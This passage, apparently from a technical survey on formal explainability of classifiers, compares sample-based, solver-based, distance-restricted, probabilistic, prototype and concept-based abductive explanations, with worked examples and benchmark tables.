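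In a second experiment, Mencía and colleagues tracked how explanations shorten as the sample grows. They used the car data and two datasets that each contain all 64 combinations of six binary features. They chose 5% of the instances to explain, then added the others to the sample at random in steps of 5%. The shortest explanations shortened fairly steadily on the two small datasets, but mostly near the end on the car data.

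The theorem gives reason to expect this late drop. Three of the car features have four possible values and the other three have three, so an explanation with two literals matches between 108 and 192 instances. If it matches 108, even a random sample of 95% of the feature space has only about a 0.4% chance of including them all. Mencía and colleagues expect faster progress from samples that concentrate on the instance being explained, but leave the design of such a strategy to future work.

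### Checking single features

The consensus approach can also provide shorter, reliable information about a decision. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every abductive explanation contains it, and *relevant* if at least one does. Mencía and colleagues show that very few queries are needed to test whether a feature is necessary. The test changes the feature to each of its other values, keeps the rest of the instance fixed, and checks whether the class ever changes.

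If changing one feature's value while keeping the others fixed changes the predicted class, the altered instance is a counterexample to every explanation without that feature, so the feature is necessary. If none of the feature's possible values changes the class, the other features are enough to guarantee it, and at least one abductive explanation uses only those. For an applicant with 20 binary features, 20 queries to the classifier identify all the necessary ones, however complicated the classifier is.

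A fixed sample can sometimes answer the same question. Mencía and colleagues give an example with four binary features, where the target is 0000 and has class 0:

| Sampled instance | Class | What it shows about the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | $f_1$ is necessary, because changing it alone changes the class |
| 0010 | 0 | $f_3$ is not necessary, because changing it alone keeps the class |
| 0110 | 1 | Together with 0010, it shows that $f_2$ is relevant |

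The last result takes two steps to derive. Because 0000 and 0010 both have class 0, "$f_1 = 0, f_2 = 0, f_4 = 0$" is a guaranteed explanation, so it contains an abductive explanation. That abductive explanation must exclude 0110, which differs from the target only on $f_2$ and $f_3$, and it must use $f_2$ to do so because $f_3$ isn't in the guaranteed explanation. The sample doesn't show whether $f_2$ or $f_4$ is necessary, but querying the classifier on 0100 and 0001 would.

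Using only the sample, Mencía and colleagues found at least one necessary feature for 7% of the zoo instances, 32% of the chess positions and 76% of the cars. They found at least one unnecessary feature for 73%, 94% and nearly 100% of them, respectively.

They suggest using necessary features to check shorter explanations from other methods. In the four-point example, the false explanation "$f_2 = 0$" of the point 00 omits $f_1$. A single query on 10 shows that $f_1$ is necessary, which refutes the explanation.

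An explanation can pass this check and still be false. In Cooper and Amgoud's earlier example, the classifier assigns class 1 if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, or if $f_3$ and $f_4$ are both 1. Flipping any one feature of 1111 doesn't change its class, so no feature is necessary. The check therefore can't reject the false explanation "$f_1 = 1$".

### The four methods compared

The table assumes the coherent versions of argumentation. As before, $m$ is the number of sampled instances and $n$ the number of features.

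| Method | Success | Coherence | Correctness guaranteed | Length of explanations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation | no (0–96% of instances explained in tests) | yes | no | minimal on the sample | can grow exponentially |
| Irrefutable explanations | yes, sometimes only with the whole instance | yes | no | 14 of 16 literals for the antelope | about $m^2n^2$ steps for one explanation |
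| Decision tree | yes | yes | no, only for the tree | 1 of 16 literals for the antelope | about $mn^2$ steps to build the tree, with binary features |
| Consensus | yes, sometimes only with the whole instance | yes | yes | on average 15 of 16 literals for the zoo and 34 of 36 for chess | about $m^2n$ steps for all explanations of one instance |

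## Abductive explanations computed from the model itself

Consensus explanations are long because the sample must contain every instance that fits them. A solver with access to the model doesn't need those instances, so it can confirm a single-literal explanation even when tens of thousands of possible animals fit it.

### The deletion algorithm

The usual method, which Ignatiev and colleagues apply to boosted trees, starts with the complete instance and shortens it:

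1. It removes one literal.
2. It asks a solver whether any instance that fits the remaining literals gets a different class.
3. If the solver proves that none does, the literal stays out. Otherwise it goes back in.
4. It repeats this until it has tried every literal once.

The earlier method for repairing a faulty explanation is the same loop with a particular order of literals.

The seven-tree zoo model classifies a bear as a mammal. It uses only seven of the bear's features, so the algorithm can drop the others immediately. That leaves milk, a backbone, and the absence of feathers, venom, fins, a tail and six legs.

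The algorithm first removes "no feathers". Feathers would raise the score for bird to 0.2853, but milk keeps the score for mammal at 0.3615, so the algorithm leaves this literal out. When it then removes "gives milk", the solver finds a counterexample, an animal with feathers and no milk that the model classifies as a bird, so the algorithm restores "gives milk". The other five features can raise the score of another class to at most 0.1946, so the algorithm drops them all, leaving "gives milk" as the final explanation.

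The order in which the algorithm tests the literals doesn't affect the bear's explanation. A bear without milk would score highest as an amphibian, so every explanation must contain milk, and milk alone is enough. Order does matter for the pit viper, whose explanation needs either the tail or venom but not both, because the algorithm keeps whichever it tests last.

The algorithm needs to try removing each literal only once. If removing a literal allows a counterexample, the algorithm puts the literal back. That literal can't become unnecessary later, because removing other literals doesn't rule out the counterexample.

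### Writing boosted trees as a formula

The solver needs the model as a formula. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give an example of a tree with two features:

| Path through the tree | Output |
|---|---|
| Age under 25 | −2 |
| Age 25 to 29 | 3 |
| Age 30 or over, income under 50K | 1 |
| Age 30 or over, income 50K or more | −1 |

Each path becomes an implication, as it did for the zoo model. With two classes, the model adds the output $o_h$ of every tree $h$ to a constant, $b$, and predicts the positive class if the total is at least 0. To test an explanation of a positive decision, the solver looks for an instance that fits the explanation, obeys all the implications and satisfies

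$$\sum_{h} o_h + b < 0.$$

For a feature with several categories, Ignatiev and colleagues use one true-or-false variable per category and require exactly one of them to be true. For a numeric feature, they use one variable for each cut-off in the trees, so the number of variables doesn't depend on how many values the feature can have. The size of the formula depends mainly on the number of paths. A class with 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, needs at most 400 implications.

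### What a correct explanation costs

The deletion algorithm calls the solver at most once per literal, but a single call can take a very long time because checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete in general. The check is much easier for some kinds of model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives a linear model with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, which assigns class 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5. The instance 10011 has a sum of 6. Changing only the first, third or fourth feature would lower the sum by 5, 3 or 2 respectively, while changing only the second or fifth would raise it by 1.

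Fixing the features with the largest of these numbers first gives a shortest explanation without a solver. With the first and third features fixed, the sum can still fall to 4, which would change the class. With the fourth fixed as well, the sum can't fall below 6, so these three literals are sufficient.

For decision trees, fast algorithms can find a minimal explanation, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding a shortest explanation is harder still, and would probably remain intractable even with a fast solver for NP-complete problems.

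In their 2019 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues also computed abductive explanations for boosted trees of moderate size, using Z3 as the solver. The table gives the average explanation lengths and computation times.

| Dataset | Features | Length: Anchors | Length: minimal | Length: shortest | Seconds: minimal | Seconds: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
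| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| german | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

The times are for replacing incorrect anchors, but computing an explanation from scratch should take about as long, because the repair method tests every literal of the instance. Anchors took between 0.10 and 0.39 seconds, so on four of the five datasets, getting a guaranteed explanation took little extra time. On the german data, it took more than 20 times as long as Anchors, and searching for the shortest explanation took a minute.

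The length of abductive explanations is a more serious objection. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller for the view that people struggle with explanations of more than nine features. The average minimal explanation on the german data is right at that limit, and the longest has 15 literals. Searching for the shortest explanation reduces the average to 6.3, which is still nearly three times the length of the anchors. But nearly all of those anchors were incorrect, so their brevity is of little use to someone who wants a guarantee.

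### Neural networks and nearby inputs

For neural networks, researchers often settle for a guarantee about inputs close to the original. A *distance-restricted* explanation $E$ of an instance $x$ satisfies

$$\forall y:\quad \lVert y - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \,\wedge\, E \subseteq y \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(y) = \kappa(x).$$

This is the condition from the earlier tests of Anchors on images, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel outside $E$. If no change within this limit affects the class, the explanation is empty.

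*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately and then freeing all those that passed would be a mistake, because freeing them together can change the class. For example, the earlier classifier assigns class 1 when at least one of two features is 1, so in the instance 11 either feature can be freed, but not both.

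FAME avoids this by computing bounds on how much each pixel could help every other class. Suppose the predicted class can afford to lose 10 points to one rival and 20 to another, and three pixels have these worst-case costs:

| Pixel | Cost against first rival | Cost against second rival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Freeing A and C together reduces the predicted class's lead over the two rival classes by at most 5 and 11 points, so neither class can overtake it. Freeing B as well would raise the first bound to 12, at which point the prediction could change, so B stays in the explanation. Because the bounds are pessimistic, FAME never frees a pixel wrongly, but it may keep some unnecessary ones, which an exact verifier can then remove.

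Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier throughout. The table gives average explanation lengths and times on an Apple M2 Pro processor. It excludes images whose class no permitted change could affect.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
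| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

Some explanations computed from bounds alone are shorter than those from VeriX+, even though only the VeriX+ explanations are guaranteed to be minimal. This can happen because minimal explanations of the same decision can differ in length.

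These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have just two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on an A100 graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The complete procedure freed only 241 on average over the full set of images, which leaves more than three-quarters of the picture in the explanation.

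Two distance-restricted explanations for different classes can't both apply to an input within the permitted distance of both original instances, because that input would have to belong to both classes. They can conflict at other inputs. For example, a classifier might predict the majority value of three binary features, with one feature allowed to change. The instance 000 stays in class 0 whichever feature changes, and 111 stays in class 1. Both explanations therefore contain no features, and as general rules they would assign every instance to both classes.

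Both are true if the reader also knows the distance. But on the digit images, Boumazouza and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by only 0.05. Another photograph or drawing of the same object usually differs by more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Allowing a stated share of exceptions

Another way to shorten explanations is to allow exceptions. A *probabilistic* explanation with threshold $\delta$ requires only that

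$$\Pr_{z}\bigl[\kappa(z) = \kappa(x) \;\big|\; E \subseteq z\bigr] \ge \delta,$$

where $z$ takes random values for the features outside $E$. In the linear example, dropping the fourth feature leaves two literals and a probability of 7/8. This resembles an anchor's precision, but Subercaseaux and colleagues give every combination of values the same probability instead of drawing on real data.

An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to hold with high probability. One of their examples is a linear model with 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the model assigns class 1 if the sum is at least 1,250. When all the features equal 1, a correct explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. Fixing only the first feature gives class 1 with probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 features will equal 1 in a random instance,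 far more than the 250 required.

Conflicts return when the instance being explained is a counterexample to a probabilistic explanation, meaning that it fits the explanation but gets a different class. In this model, the instance with $f_1 = 1$ and zeros everywhere else has a sum of 1,000 and gets class 0, but it fits the explanation "$f_1 = 1$" for class 1. Any explanation for class 0 computed from this instance consists of the instance's own feature values, so the instance fits both explanations and they conflict. The same argument applies to every counterexample to a probabilistic explanation. Raising the threshold makes such cases rarer, but only a threshold of 1 removes them.

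Probabilistic explanations aren't necessarily easier to compute either. For decision trees, finding even a minimal one is NP-hard, although finding a minimal explanation that holds without exception is easy. For linear models, finding the shortest probabilistic explanation for an exact threshold is also hard, partly because a tiny change in the threshold can greatly change its length.

Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this problem for linear models by choosing a threshold at random from a narrow range around the requested one. They estimate the probabilities by sampling and use a binary search to decide how many of the highest-ranked features to include. They argue that if a refused loan applicant asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants, they won't mind one that holds for 94.9997%. A bank that legally needs at least 95% can set the whole range above 95%. This method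 doesn't extend to decision trees or neural networks, where even approximating the shortest explanation is hard.

### Counting only possible inputs

Explanations also get shorter when they only have to hold for possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation of a possible instance contains one that is minimal under the constraints that determine which inputs are possible. These constraints affect coherence as well as the tests of LIME and Anchors, where it is disputed whether impossible inputs should count.

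Two explanations that are correct for all possible inputs can conflict only on impossible inputs. In the earlier two-feature example where 10 is impossible, "$f_2 = 0$" explains the class of 00, and "$f_1 = 1$" explains the class of 11. Both fit 10, which the constraint rules out. If 10 occurs anyway, the constraint was wrong, and so is "$f_2 = 0$", because the classifier assigns 10 to class 1.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that copies its last feature, under a constraint that the last feature is 1 exactly when the number of other features equal to 1 is at least half the total number of features. With 20 features, this means at least ten of the other 19. If all 20 equal 1, any ten of those 19 are enough to guarantee the class, which gives 92,378 explanations in addition to the one that uses only the last feature.

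They solve this problem by preferring explanations that cover more instances. Only "$f_{20} = 1$" remains, because it covers every possible instance that any of the others covers. Finding such an explanation is harder than finding an ordinary one, since the method has to compare coverage as well as look for counterexamples.

### Several explanations of one decision

Even without constraints, one decision can have a huge number of correct explanations. A user who sees only one may think the features it leaves out, such as the pit viper's venom, don't matter.

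*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) combines all the abductive explanations into one score per feature. Each score is a Shapley value, the game-theory measure behind SHAP, which averages how much a feature contributes when it joins different groups of other features. Here, a group is worth 1 if its literals are a correct sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, so a feature's score is 0 exactly when no abductive explanation contains it.

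They argue that SHAP's own scores can mislead because SHAP values a group by the model's average output. One of their examples predicts a number from two binary features:

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance 11, $f_1 = 1$ alone guarantees the prediction, and $f_2$ has no effect once $f_1$ is 1. Yet SHAP gives $f_1$ a score of 0 and $f_2$ a score of 0.25. Fixing $f_1$ first raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1, but fixing it after $f_2$ lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. Under the new definition, $f_1$ scores 1 and $f_2$ scores 0.

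The scores are a reasonable summary, but they don't show which features work together. They also take a lot of computation, because the method has to test many groups of features for sufficiency. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues test the groups only on a sample, so the scores no longer describe the whole feature space.

### Access to the model

Unlike LIME and Anchors, a solver needs the model's trees or weights. Users without access to them have to rely on sample-based explanations, which have the limits described earlier. This restriction is serious for researchers studying someone else's model, but less so for a bank explaining its own decisions.

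A refused applicant still has to trust that the bank gave the solver the model it uses. Applicants can partly check this with the coherence test, since a conflict between their explanations would show that the bank had made a mistake, changed the model or given a false explanation.

### Units larger than a pixel

An explanation that lists 200 pixels, or fragments of words, may be correct but mean little to anyone. Explanations that use exact numbers have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the age and income tree is a complete model, and it accepts a 27-year-old who earns 40K. The abductive explanation is "age = 27", which covers only people of that age. But the tree treats all ages from 25 to 29 the same, so the explanation can use that range and remain correct. Adding "income under 50K" would let the age range extend to 25 and over. Ranges therefore make an explanation more general,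 but sometimes require an extra literal.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) explains image classifications using the network's internal features instead of pixels. The networks it covers compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, which are typical parts of training images. They normally explain a decision by listing the prototypes that match best.

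In their illustration, a network has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The labels in the table are there to help the reader; the network doesn't produce them.

| Prototype | Match | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

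Multiplying the matches by the weights gives 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal. The usual explanation would be the best match, the royal beak at 8. But another image could have the same match for the royal beak, along with matches of 6 and 7 for the emperor beak and neck patch. It would score 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the explanation isn't sufficient.

Soria and colleagues add the next best match until the class is certain. In this example, the second match is the emperor neck patch, at 3, so every prototype outside the explanation can match by at most 3. In the worst case, emperor scores 81 and royal 95, so the two matches guarantee that the classifier chooses royal. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because the decision depends on it being a weak match.

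On real datasets, these explanations were often far longer. They averaged 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 41 for CIFAR-10, 239 for a dataset of 200 bird species and 897 for CIFAR-100, where the network has at most 1,000. The usual explanation shows about ten, so it is rarely sufficient on any dataset but the digits. Soria and colleagues concede that people can't interpret explanations of this size, and regard the length as a finding about the networks. That is fair, because these networks are reputed to be interpretable by design. Explanations were also longer for incorrect predictions, averaging 62 prototypes on CIFAR-10 compared with 37 for correct ones, so a long explanation may be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong.

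In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) build explanations from concepts that people can name, such as "harbour" or "forest". They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to help find the direction that corresponds to each concept in the network's internal representation. They can then erase a concept from an image's representation and see whether the predicted class changes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class, whichever of the other concepts they erase.

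With $n$ other concepts there are $2^n$ combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If the prediction stays the same when all the other concepts are erased, it must then stay the same for every other combination, so one test is enough. This makes the method practical for standard image classifiers such as ResNet18 and VGG19, and the explanations are short. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is sufficient, which suggests that the network relies on the background.

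However, the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. It covers only edited versions of one image's representation, so it doesn't mean the network classifies every picture of a harbour as a ship. It also depends on the assumption about restored concepts, which has only experimental support, and on erasing one concept without disturbing others, which doesn't always work in practice.

### What a correct explanation leaves open

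Chagas and colleagues note that an abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the model's confidence in it. The bear's score for mammal exceeds the next best score by 0.35. An animal with both milk and feathers also fits "gives milk", but its score for mammal exceeds its score for bird by only 0.08. To address this, they change the deletion algorithm so that the solver finds the least confident prediction that fits the remaining literals, rather than checking whether the class can change. The algorithm drops a literal only if the confidence of that prediction is still above a chosen threshold. In their experiments with boosted trees, this made explanations only slightly longer.

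Correctness also treats all mistakes as equally important. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, object that confusing a stop sign with a "no passing" sign is much less dangerous than confusing it with a 60 km/h sign. Their method lets the user choose the dangerous class and ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between that class and the correct one. It then finds the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can change slightly without causing the classifier to predict the dangerous class. Unlike an abductive explanation, this group contains the pixels that can change slightly while the rest stay fixed.

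A correct explanation may also not help the person who receives it. An applicant who reads "Refused because under 25" doesn't learn of anything they could do to change the decision, other than wait. A contrastive explanation, which lists changes that would alter the decision, is more useful to that applicant.

An explanation also doesn't have to describe a cause. In the earlier loan example, "no payslip" guaranteed refusal among possible applicants, although the classifier didn't use payslips. Without constraints, a minimal explanation can't include a feature that the model ignores, but it still describes only the model. If someone records a pigeon's crop milk as milk, "gives milk" will be a correct explanation of why the seven-tree model classifies the pigeon as a mammal.
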